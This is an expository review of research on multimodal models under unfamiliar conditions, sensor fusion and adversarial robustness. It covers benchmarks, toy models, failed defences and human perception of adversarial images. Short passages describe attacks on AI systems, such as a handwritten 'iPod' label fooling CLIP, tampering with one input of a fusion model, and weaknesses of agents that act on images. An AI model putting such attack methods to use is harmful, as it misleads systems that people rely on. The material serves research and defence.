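The largest test of multimodal models in unfamiliar conditions is MMDG-Bench. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on six data sets to compare plain joint training with eight specialized methods. All the methods used the same data splits, encoders and tuning procedure. The table gives average accuracy in environments not seen in training. For comparison, it also gives the accuracy of a network trained on the test environment itself.

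| Task and inputs | Plain training | Best specialized method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions: video, sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons: video, sound | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in a motor: vibration, sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative opinions: video, sound, text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the specialized methods' gains marginal. That is fair for the opinion data and for the data on people, animals and cartoons, where the two-point gain is about as large as the variation between training runs. But it understates the gains of five points on the kitchen data and eight on the motor data. Still, no method was reliably best. MBCD did best on the kitchen data but came last on the motor data, slightly behind plain training.

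For the two action tasks, the methods were also tested with optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves. On the kitchen task, eight of the nine methods did better with all three inputs than with their best pair, and the average gain over all nine was about one point. On the task with people, animals and cartoons, five did better and four did worse, and the average change was almost zero. One reason for the small gains may be that software computes optical flow from the video frames, so whatever spoils the video will probably spoil the flow too, even though the network receives it as a different type of input.

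Broad training on a single kind of input can matter much more than combining several. A large version of CLIP, which was not trained on these clips and used no sound, recognized the actions of people, animals and cartoons 91.1% of the time. This is 20 points better than the best specialized method using video and sound, and nearly as good as training on the test environment. This advantage did not carry over to the kitchens, where the same model scored 33.0%.

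### When an input fails

Dong and colleagues then damaged one input at a time in the tests with people, animals and cartoons. Adding wind noise to the sound lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 4.2 points for every method but one. Blurring the video lowered it by 8 to 13 points. Removing the sound lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points, while removing the video lowered it by 37 to 44.

The sound didn't contain enough information about the actions for a network to do well without video. A network trained on both inputs in the plain way scored 28.5% when it had to work from sound alone, and a network trained only on sound, with a stronger encoder, scored the same. The low score therefore doesn't show that the networks had learned to depend too much on video. The two inputs were barely redundant, so no method of training could have made one a good substitute for the other.

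The motor tests are better evidence of learned dependence. The networks learned to diagnose faults under one operating condition and were tested under another. The table shows the results for two of the methods.

| Inputs available | MBCD | RNA-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration and sound | 63.3% | 56.1% |
| Vibration only | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Sound only | 53.1% | 16.1% |

The motor had six possible states, so 16% is about what guessing would give. RNA-Net's result shows that vibration alone can be enough for a correct diagnosis in two cases out of three, but MBCD couldn't use the same vibration data without the sound. RNA-Net's accuracy rose by 11.5 points when it lost the sound, so the second input had been making that network less accurate.

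In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence more directly. They trained nine types of model on text and images together, using each of three data sets, and then tested them on text alone. For comparison, they trained models of the same design on only text. When given text alone, the jointly trained models did worse than the text-only models in all 27 settings. In 26 of them, as expected, the jointly trained model with both inputs did best of the three.

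In 11 of the 27 settings, the text-only model led by less than one point of F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. Some of those differences are within the variation between runs. The lead was much larger, from 2.4 to 15.5 points, on SNLI-VE, a task in which the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence. The largest lead was over a model with cross-attention, which scored 86.6 with both inputs and 66.4 without the image, compared with 81.9 for a text-only model. Removing the image therefore lowered the cross-attention model's score by about 20 points. About 5 of those points reflect the benefit of having the image, and the other 15 are due to the model's learned dependence on it.

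A score of 81.9 is suspiciously high for a model judging whether a sentence fits a picture it can't see. The text-only model probably learned some of the clues in the wording of SNLI-VE's sentences. But Sui and colleagues report the same pattern on other data sets without such clues. The joint models also weren't trained on the blank input that replaced the image, which may explain part of their drop in score.

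### How a spare becomes a liability

A second input can make a model perform worse, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has to decide whether someone in a kitchen is chopping, with $y=1$ for yes and $y=-1$ for no. The loudness of the sound is $y+b$, where $b$ is noise from an extractor fan and has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The video shows how fast the fan is turning, which gives $b$ exactly. The rhythm of the sound gives $y+e$, where $e$ is random noise with standard deviation 1.

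With both inputs, the model can subtract the fan's contribution from the loudness and get $(y+b)-b=y$, which is always right. Training to minimize squared error leads to this solution and gives rhythm a weight of zero. If the video then fails and the model receives a zero in its place, it outputs $y+b$. With normally distributed noise, the sign of this output is right only 63% of the time. A model trained on sound alone would have relied mainly on rhythm and been right 85% of the time. If the video shows a different fan, the joint model subtracts the wrong amount and is right 59% of the time.

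Rhythm was a good backup cue in the training data, but the model did not use it because the combination of loudness and video had already removed the error. That combination fails if either input fails. A system that needs two sensors at once is less robust than one that can use either, even when both systems have the same inputs.

### When the inputs contradict each other

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested how ten models that take video, sound and text respond to contradictory inputs. The researchers chose 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or a ticking clock, that people could identify at least 93% of the time from any one of the three inputs. Each question required the model to recognize the subject and know a fact about it. The researchers replaced one, two or all three inputs with material about other subjects. The models could choose one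 of four answers or decline to answer.

With three matching inputs, the models were right about 90% of the time. Replacing the sound made almost no difference, and replacing the video lowered accuracy by 6 points. Replacing the text lowered it by 19.5 points, even though the sight and the sound still agreed with each other. Models that followed the majority of their inputs would have suffered equally in the three cases. (An attacker who knew this would alter the text.)

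The models also used the inputs unequally when only one was correct. They were right 79.6% of the time when the correct input was the text, 68.7% when it was the video and 36.4% when it was the sound. Some of the difference may be because the texts were whole passages, which may have contained more information than the clips.

When all three inputs were wrong, declining to answer was nearly always the right choice, and the human annotators chose it about 98% of the time. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models declined between 14% and 81% of the time. They were also far too confident. With two inputs replaced, Gemini 2.5 was right 70.5% of the time in one version of the test, but its average confidence was 98.5%. Asking models to reason step by step generally brought their rate of declining closer to the annotators', but made most of them even more confident.

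The comparison with people doesn't show how they would react spontaneously, because the annotators followed a procedure of identifying each input separately and then counting how many supported each answer. They also nearly always answered when two of the three inputs were wrong, which seems possible only because the list of answers gave them a hint, since usually just one of three unrelated subjects would match an option. Two of the models were also tested without the list, and their accuracy with two wrong inputs fell by more than 60 points.

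The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. But the errors are what we would expect from systems that learned mostly from inputs that agree. People who notice a large conflict between sight and sound can infer that the two have different causes, but Al Nazi and colleagues found that the models rarely checked whether their inputs agreed.

### Practising without an input

The most direct remedy is modality dropout, which hides whole inputs at random during training, extending the earlier idea of hiding each cue in turn. In the kitchen example, hiding the video in half the training examples changes the weights to 0.1 for loudness, -0.1 for the fan and 0.45 for rhythm. Accuracy rises from 63% to 85% without the video and from 59% to 81% with the wrong video. But accuracy with both inputs falls from 100% to 89%, because the model has to use the same weights whether or not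 the video is present. A network that can detect when the video is missing could learn a different rule for each situation and avoid most of that loss of accuracy.

Real networks do seem able to learn to handle a missing input with little or no loss of accuracy when both inputs are present. When Dong and colleagues added modality dropout to plain training on people, animals and cartoons, accuracy with both inputs stayed at 68.9%, while accuracy with sound alone rose from 28.5% to 32.7%. The small gain is understandable given how little information the sound contained. Sui and colleagues' cross-attention model had more room to improve. Training it both with and without the image raised its score on text alone from 66.4 to about 80, close to that of the text-only model, and lowered its score with both inputs by less than one point.

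They also developed a way to repair a model after training. The method finds the layer where the joint model differs most harmfully from a text-only one, then turns the directions that layer responds to most strongly towards those of the text-only model. This raised the same score to 74.4 and barely reduced performance when the image was present. It did not help BLIP-2, a larger model in which the dependence may be spread over many layers.

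Training a model with some inputs missing doesn't guarantee that it will work without them, though. MBCD includes a form of modality dropout, but it was the method that fell to chance level when the motor tests removed the sound.

Balanced training tackles modality competition instead. Some methods strengthen the learning signal for the weaker encoder, and others train the encoders in turn. Xia and colleagues add a penalty when the two encoders' features for the same clip are more than a set distance apart. They don't force the features to be identical, because that would discard information found in only one input. Adding this penalty to the best of the seven existing methods raised accuracy on the actors' emotions from 77.7% to 79.4% with both inputs, and improved each encoder alone. Yarici and AlRegib reward each encoder for keeping its features varied, so that it retains those that would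 work in other kitchens. This improved accuracy in new environments by about 5% over standard fusion.

Balancing and dropout improve what each input can contribute, and a well-trained encoder is a better backup when another input degrades. But neither method detects the degradation, such as a camera going out of focus, so the model still needs a way to determine when to rely on the backup.

### Weights that follow reliability

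Some models try to estimate how trustworthy each input is and weight it accordingly. Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, use nearly the same formula as the research on sight and touch. Each available input $m$ provides an estimate $\mu_m$ with variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the model also gives it a weight $r_m$ between 0 and 1. The combined estimate is

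$$\mu=\frac{\sum_m r_m\,\mu_m/\sigma_m^2}{1+\sum_m r_m/\sigma_m^2}.$$

The 1 in the denominator comes from a starting assumption that the estimate is near zero. Without that term, and with every $r_m$ equal to 1, the formula is the inverse-variance average. If an input is missing, the model leaves it out of both sums.

The model has to learn the weights used in the formula, which is difficult for two reasons. First, only the ratio $r_m/\sigma_m^2$ affects the answer. Doubling both $r_m$ and $\sigma_m^2$ leaves the answer unchanged, so training can't ensure that $r_m$ measures quality in particular. Second, the network computes each weight from the same input whose quality is in doubt.

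Palo and colleagues tested this on a model that detects enlarged hearts from chest X-rays, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and laboratory results. They corrupted one input at a time, in ways not used during training.

| Weight $r_m$ given to the corrupted input | Clean | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| ECG | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
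| X-ray | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The model handled the laboratory results well, even when they were all replaced with random numbers. It weighted the ECG appropriately until the noise became severe, and then gave it more weight than when it was clean. It also estimated a lower variance for the noisy ECG, so the ratio that determines the ECG's influence nearly doubled, and diagnoses became less accurate. The X-ray's weight also rose when the image was blurred, but this did little harm because the blurring hardly affected the diagnoses.

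In the experiments on sight and touch, people usually shifted the weight they gave each sense in the right direction within a second, although they too can overrate a sense that has become very unreliable.

Learned weights can still help. In a second task, models predicted which hospital patients would die within 48 hours. The researchers measured the chance that a patient who died received a higher risk score than one who survived, averaged over all 14 ways of removing some of the four inputs. This was 0.786 with plain fusion. Adding reliability weights alone raised it only to 0.788, while training with missing inputs raised it to 0.812. The weights helped more in the full system, where they raised it from 0.810 to 0.825. Most of the protection came from training, as it did for the models that Sui and colleagues retrained.

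Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, found similar failures in an established way of estimating uncertainty. When they added noise to pictures of the actors' faces, the weights barely responded to mild noise, and still gave the picture considerable influence when the noise was extreme. They also point out that adjustable weights can penalize the same input twice. Their network already relied four times as heavily on the voice as on the face. If a reliability estimate then gives the face a weight of 0.25 and the voice 0.75, the face's real share of the influence is

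$$\frac{0.25\times0.4}{0.25\times0.4+0.75\times1.6}\approx 8\%.$$

For this reason, adjustable weights can do worse than fixed ones.

To solve this, they add known amounts of noise during training and teach the network to estimate the amount. They also measure how much the answer changes when each input is removed, and correct the weights for the network's existing preference. When half the data carried moderate noise, accuracy on the emotion task fell from 70.0% to 67.5%, while the best earlier method's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 60.3%. The system did equally well with a type of noise it hadn't been trained on. On a set of images with text, though, its lead under severe noise was only about one point.

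This kind of noise estimator may detect that a picture is grainy, but it has no obvious way to detect when a sharp picture shows the wrong thing.

### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Makers of self-driving cars disagree about whether extra inputs are worth having. Waymo uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The system it announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars, and the company argues that overlapping sensors with different strengths let its cars handle darkness and bad weather. Tesla relies on cameras, and in 2021 it began building some of its North American cars without radar. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that radar and lidar make driving less safe because, when their readings conflict with the cameras', the car can't determine which is correct.

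Musk's worry is reasonable. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described cars slowing down needlessly because radar had confused a bridge over the road with a stationary obstacle. Tesla chose that example, but the motor tests also included a network that improved when it lost a sensor. Cheaper cars can also collect data in more places, which may help more than another sensor would. In Dong and colleagues' tests of plain joint training with video and sound, adding a second training environment raised accuracy by 8.5 points in the kitchens and 7.4 points with people, animals and cartoons. Adding optical flow as a third input to the same training raised accuracy by 3.2 points in the kitchens but lowered it by 1.0 point in the other test. However, optical flow is a much less independent input than lidar, so this comparison probably understates what a good extra sensor can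 do.

The argument for adding other types of sensor is that cameras can fail for the same reason. Darkness and glare can affect several at once, and a network that misjudges the distance to an unfamiliar object may do so from every angle. Lidar supplies its own light and measures distance directly, and radar works in fog that blocks both cameras and lidar. A car with only cameras doesn't have to reconcile conflicting readings from different types of sensor, but it has fewer ways to detect camera errors.

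Engineers can decide in advance which sensor to trust in some cases where readings conflict, for example by favouring lidar at night and cameras by day. Wei and colleagues note that such rules often generalize poorly to unforeseen conditions.

Crash records can't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the two companies' cars also differ in their software, maps, routes and human supervision. In a fairer test, researchers would use recordings from cars with all three types of sensor to train one system on all the data and another on the camera data alone. They would put equal effort into both systems and compare them in rare conditions, including some in which a sensor is faulty. The result would depend on how they trained the system that uses all the sensors. If its training included no faulty sensors, it could do worse than the camera-only system, for the same reason that Sui and colleagues'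 joint models did worse than the text-only ones.

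## Many weak cues against an adversary

A faulty radar's errors don't depend on what the cameras show, but an attacker can choose the errors and push every cue a model uses towards the same wrong answer. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses how this can affect a model that pools many weak cues.

### One good cue and ten thousand weak ones

In their example, the label $y$ is 1 or -1 with equal probability. Let 1 stand for a cow and -1 for a camel. There is one strong cue, $x_1$, and there are $d$ weak ones:

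$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1).$$

The strong cue is right with probability $p$, which Tsipras and colleagues set at 0.95. Each weak cue comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ for cows and $-\eta$ for camels. Given the label, all the cues are independent.

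Let $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. A single weak cue is then right 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 for cows and a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$. It is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is right 99.87% of the time. That is nearly five points more accurate than the good cue, so a model trained only for accuracy will rely mainly on the weak cues.

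Suppose an attacker can change each cue by up to 0.06. For a cow, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from every weak cue. The expected average falls from 0.03 to -0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The change is too small to notice in any one cue, since each already varies by about 1 from cow to cow. If each cue instead moves up or down by 0.06 at random, the changes almost cancel.

| Classifier | No change | Random changes of 0.06 | Coordinated changes of 0.06 |
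|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak cues | 99.87% | 99.86% | 0.13% |
| Best combination of all the cues | 99.95% | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| Strong cue alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In the second row, every cue has the weight that is best for ordinary data. These weights do hardly any better under attack, because the weak cues together typically supply about six times as much evidence as the strong one.

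Adding more weak cues of the same quality wouldn't help much. A coordinated shift of 0.03 brings their average to zero no matter how many there are. Extra cues only make the result more certain on either side of that point. With 100,000 cues instead of 10,000, accuracy rises from 84% to 99.9% under a shift of 0.02, but falls from 16% to 0.08% under a shift of 0.04.

### Why a cleverer classifier doesn't escape

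Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can do well on both counts with these data. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy against an attacker who can shift each cue by $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

When $p$ is 0.95, this is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary data can then have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% accuracy can have at most 76%.

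The 19 arises because the classifier can't distinguish an attacked cow whose strong cue is right from an ordinary camel whose strong cue is wrong. In both, the strong cue indicates a cow and the weak cues look like a camel's, so the classifier has to treat them the same way. Only 5% of ordinary camels look like this, but 95% of attacked cows do, so for every such camel the classifier gets right by trusting the weak cues, it gets 19 attacked cows wrong.

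A classifier that uses only the strong cue reaches the limit, with 95% accuracy in both conditions. Ordinary training does not produce that classifier. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the weak cues are slightly better, with $\eta$ at least $4/\sqrt d$, a standard linear classifier is over 99% accurate on ordinary data and under 1% accurate against the attack. Adversarial training, which trains the model to answer correctly on inputs altered by the attack, leads it to rely on the strong cue instead.

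### What the model assumes

Which policy is safer depends on how the model limits the attacker. Here the limit applies to each cue separately, so the attacker can change 10,000 cues as easily as one. Suppose the limit instead applied to the total distance moved, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker would then need to move a distance of $0.03\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=3$ to bring the weak average to zero, but only 1 to bring the strong cue to zero. An attacker limited to a distance of 1.5 could make the strong cue wrong every time, but the average of the weak cues would still be right 93% of the time, so pooling would be safer.

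Limiting how far each cue can shift is reasonable for an attacker who controls an image file and can alter every pixel slightly, but less so for one with a sticker, who can change a few pixels a lot. In the model, the attacker can also shift every weak cue. If the attacker could shift only a fifth of them by 0.06, the average of all the weak cues would still be right 96% of the time.

Finally, the model assumes that nothing in the data is both accurate and hard to change. If $p$ were 1, the strong cue would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and the theorem would no longer rule anything out. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, distinguishes changes that alter the true class from changes that don't. If the input determines the class and no permitted change alters it, the correct labelling is a perfectly accurate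 and robust classifier. Photographs are probably closer to this case, since faint changes to the pixels don't turn a cow into a camel. But training may not find such a classifier. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, describe data for which a perfect robust classifier exists, but minimizing any standard measure of error misses it because an accurate but fragile classifier also achieves low error.

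### Useful cues that people can't see

Ilyas and colleagues argued that real photographs contain cues like the weak ones in this model. They call a feature $f$ useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb E[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

In the example above, the first quantity is 0.9 for the strong cue and 0.03 for a weak one. The worst change of 0.06 lowers these to 0.84 and -0.03, so the weak cue is useful but not robust.

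To look for such features in the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they made faint changes to each training picture until an ordinary classifier put it in another class, then labelled the picture with that class. An altered dog might be labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

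When every class had a fixed replacement label, the classifier was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the replacements were fixed, anything it learned from the visible object, such as a dog, could only lower its score. When the replacement labels were random, it scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained normally. The faint changes must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs.

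This also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another trained separately. Both have probably learned the same fragile patterns. An ensemble of such networks would have little protection, because combining networks doesn't remove the errors they share.

### What later work has revised

Ilyas and colleagues never claimed that fragile features cause every adversarial example, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran's work constructing examples without them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful fragile features are. They made one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly fragile ones, then trained networks on each in four ways. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, fragile features gave 64.5% of the accuracy of ordinary images when training used labels, but only 7.4% when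 networks learned without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture. Robust features gave 88.0% with labels and 77.5% with the matching method.

So the fragile features seem to be shortcuts that suit training with labels. That is still a problem for anyone who trains this way, but it suggests that the fragility doesn't come from the photographs alone. Li and colleagues also found that the supposedly robust images gave little robustness under other kinds of training, and only limited robustness under training with labels when they used stronger attacks.

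Another line of work looks at how a network stores its cues. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the features have to overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature $j$ as

$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(\mathbf v_j\cdot\mathbf v_i),$$

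where $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $\mathbf v_i$ is its direction in the network. Suppose 100 features that have nothing to do with camels each overlap with "camel" by 0.1. If an attacker raises the activity of each by 0.1, the reading for "camel" rises by 1. With random changes of the same size, it would typically move by about 0.1. Cues that are independent in the world can therefore fail together because of how the network packs them.

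In small artificial networks, a standard search found attacks that almost matched the ones this theory predicts. The share of attacks that also worked on another network rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further and treats superposition as a serious candidate for the main cause.

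Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training made the network drop all the weak features and keep all the strong ones. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacks were several times larger than a weak feature's maximum value, so a network could hardly have kept the weak features.

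### A defence modelled on the eye

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, applied something close to the argument from redundancy to this problem. They point out that people recognize a cat from many different views, because their eyes constantly make tiny movements and the distance and blur vary. Their defence therefore gives the network several copies of each picture at once, at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts, and changes of contrast and colour.

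Fort and Lakshminarayanan also use redundancy inside the network. When an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, the middle layers often still represent a dog. They therefore take predictions from several layers and combine them with a rule called CrossMax, which is based on auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The rule adjusts the scores so that no layer can dominate, then uses the median or third-highest score for each class instead of the average.

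They reported about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The attack could change each colour value of a pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. These results rivalled those of the best existing defences, without any adversarial training.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested the released version of the defence. The original test had found accuracy under attack of 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Stronger attacks reduced these to 11% and 14%. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, so the defence gave almost no protection there.

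The first test was misleading because the attack missed harmful changes that still existed. Such attacks usually find a harmful change by following the slope of the model's error, but the random noise made the slope different at every step, and CrossMax hid much of the remaining slope. Zhang and colleagues averaged over the randomness, searched for longer, and designed attacks against a version that used a plain average in place of CrossMax. Those attacks also worked on the real model. A simple check would have revealed the problem. When they modified the model so that every picture was certain to have a harmful change nearby, the original attack found one for only 60% of the pictures.

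The re-evaluation also had to be corrected, because a bug in its first version allowed changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Each stage of the attack measured the limit from the previous stage's result. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. They are based on 100 test pictures per data set and don't cover the larger unreleased models behind the 72% or the versions that added adversarial training.

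Fort and Lakshminarayanan had another reason for confidence because attacks on their model produced changes people could recognize, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Robust models often have this property, but Zhang and colleagues showed that a fragile model can too.

### The state of robustness in 2026

Most defences tested only by attacking them have failed in this way, and adversarial training is the main exception. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes a re-test of more than 50 defended models in which the original results often turned out to be more than ten points too high.

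*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, the newest from 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model was right 93.6% of the time on ordinary pictures and 75.3% of the time under attacks with the same limit of 8 steps per colour value. The best ordinary model was right 99.5% of the time on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than ordinary models of the same design. Ordinary models may get some of their extra accuracy from fragile cues, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, but these comparisons can't show how much.

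In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues still treated models of this kind as the state of the art in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The best of their four ImageNet models scored 79.7% on ordinary pictures and 62.3% when an attacker could change each colour value by 4 steps. Even the best defences therefore still fail on more than a third of pictures when an attacker makes changes that people can hardly see.

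Robustness to one kind of attack also doesn't guarantee robustness to others. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Attacking one input

Using several kinds of input can protect a model against an attacker who can reach only one of them, but this depends on how the model combines them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out that when an ensemble averages scores, an attacker can concentrate on one member and push its score far enough to outweigh the rest. The same attack works on a model that averages scores from different inputs. Suppose a car's camera, lidar and radar each favour "pedestrian" over "empty road" by 3 points, and an attacker changes the camera's score to -10. The average becomes $(3+3-10)/3=-1.3$, so the car classifies the road as empty. The median is still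 3, so a car that used the median would still detect the pedestrian.

The median works as long as the attacker tampers with fewer than half the inputs. With only two inputs there is no majority, so the designer has to decide in advance which is harder to tamper with.

Misleading text is the simplest attack of this kind. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP identified the apple as an iPod even though it still looked like an apple. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, where writing in the picture often helps predict the caption. The attack took only a pen and paper, and the note reached CLIP through the same camera as the visual evidence it outweighed. Such attacks could do more harm to AI agents that act on what they see and read. *Auto-ART* mentions research that found systematic weaknesses in how such agents interpret images and use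 tools.

A model could also check whether its cues agree and decline to answer when they don't. Suppose it declined whenever the average of the 10,000 weak cues disagreed with the strong cue. It would decline on about 5% of ordinary inputs and 95% of attacked ones. It would get nearly all the remaining attacked inputs wrong, but these make up only 5% of all attacked inputs, whereas the average alone gets 99.87% wrong. The attacker could still force the model to decline, which may be harmless for a photo library but not for a car on a motorway.

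This check works because the attacker can't reach the strong cue. CrossMax was also a kind of agreement check, but all the layers it compared used the same pixels, so one set of changes could make enough of them wrong at once. Checking a camera against lidar is more promising because the attacker would have to produce consistent false readings in two physical instruments. A fair test would use an attacker who knows about the check and tries to do this.

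Current models may not make even simple checks. The ones in the earlier tests with contradictory video, sound and text rarely did.

### Do adversarial images sway people?

Pictures altered to fool networks also affect people slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people given only a brief look at each picture made more mistakes on altered pictures than on the originals. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the time limit. People saw two nearly identical versions of a picture, such as an omelette, one altered to make networks see a cat and the other to make them see a truck, and were asked which looked more like a cat. When each colour value changed by at most 2 steps, people picked the version that networks would pick in 52% of trials,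 where guessing would give 50%. A network that wasn't used to design the changes picked that version in 85.3% of trials.

The effect is reliable across hundreds of participants, but it is tiny, and the question requires people to use evidence they would normally ignore. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people what was in a picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of 16 steps. So people seem to be sensitive to some of these weak cues but give them little weight.

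Larger changes can mislead people badly if they are designed using a robust network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) kept each altered picture within a fixed distance of the original, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 8% of its range. They showed each picture for a fifth of a second and asked people to choose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal when the changes were designed using a robust, adversarially trained network. Changes designed using an ordinary network hardly affected people.

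These changes are about five times as large as the ImageNet limit of 4 steps, and many add recognizable parts of another animal. In Liu's terms, some may alter what the picture really shows, in which case people who report the new animal aren't mistaken. The difference between the two networks is more informative. Attacks on the ordinary network exploit cues that people barely use, while attacks on the robust one have to change cues that people also rely on.

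Older studies disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) found that people can often predict which label a network will give to an image designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reported that this agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. With better controls, the agreement fell almost to chance.

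Robust training doesn't make a network classify images as people do, either. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust networks gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, but the average for a pair had to be 50%, because every choice matched exactly one of the two networks. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in designing the images. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

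### When robust training favours the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can encourage reliance on spurious cues, even though it discourages reliance on fragile ones.

Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of an object cue and a background cue of equal strength, and an attacker can change the cues by a total distance of $\epsilon$. If all the weight is on the object, the attacker can move the output by $\epsilon$. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the attacker has to split the change between the two cues and can move the output by only $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}\,\epsilon\approx0.71\epsilon$. Adversarial training will therefore keep some weight on the background, even though the background causes some mistakes.

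When the attacker can change each cue separately by up to a fixed limit, spreading the weight across cues gives no protection, but relying on a cue with a stronger signal does. In the earlier example where one cue's signal was three times as strong as the other's, ordinary training gave them weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Adversarial training with a small limit on each cue gives weights of $1/3$ and 0, because the strong cue alone produces the same output with less total weight for the attacker to exploit. If the strong cue is grass, the model becomes slightly harder to attack but stops using the only cue that would have worked on a beach.

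Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks on pictures with swapped backgrounds. Ten had been trained against image changes limited in total distance, and ten against changes limited at each pixel. When the new background came from a different class, nine of the first ten lost more accuracy than ordinary networks. One of them lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary version. Only five of the second ten did worse, so there was no clear effect. On Waterbirds, all ten of the first group and six of the second did worse. The larger loss is therefore well supported for the total-distance limit, a common form of adversarial training, but doubtful for the per-pixel limit. All the networks were of the same fairly old type.

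They also found that a spurious cue can make a model harder to attack. They gave CIFAR-10 pictures a faint red or green tint that correlated with particular classes, and trained networks on them. The networks resisted attacks better the more closely the tint followed the class, when tested on pictures where the tint matched the class as often as in training.
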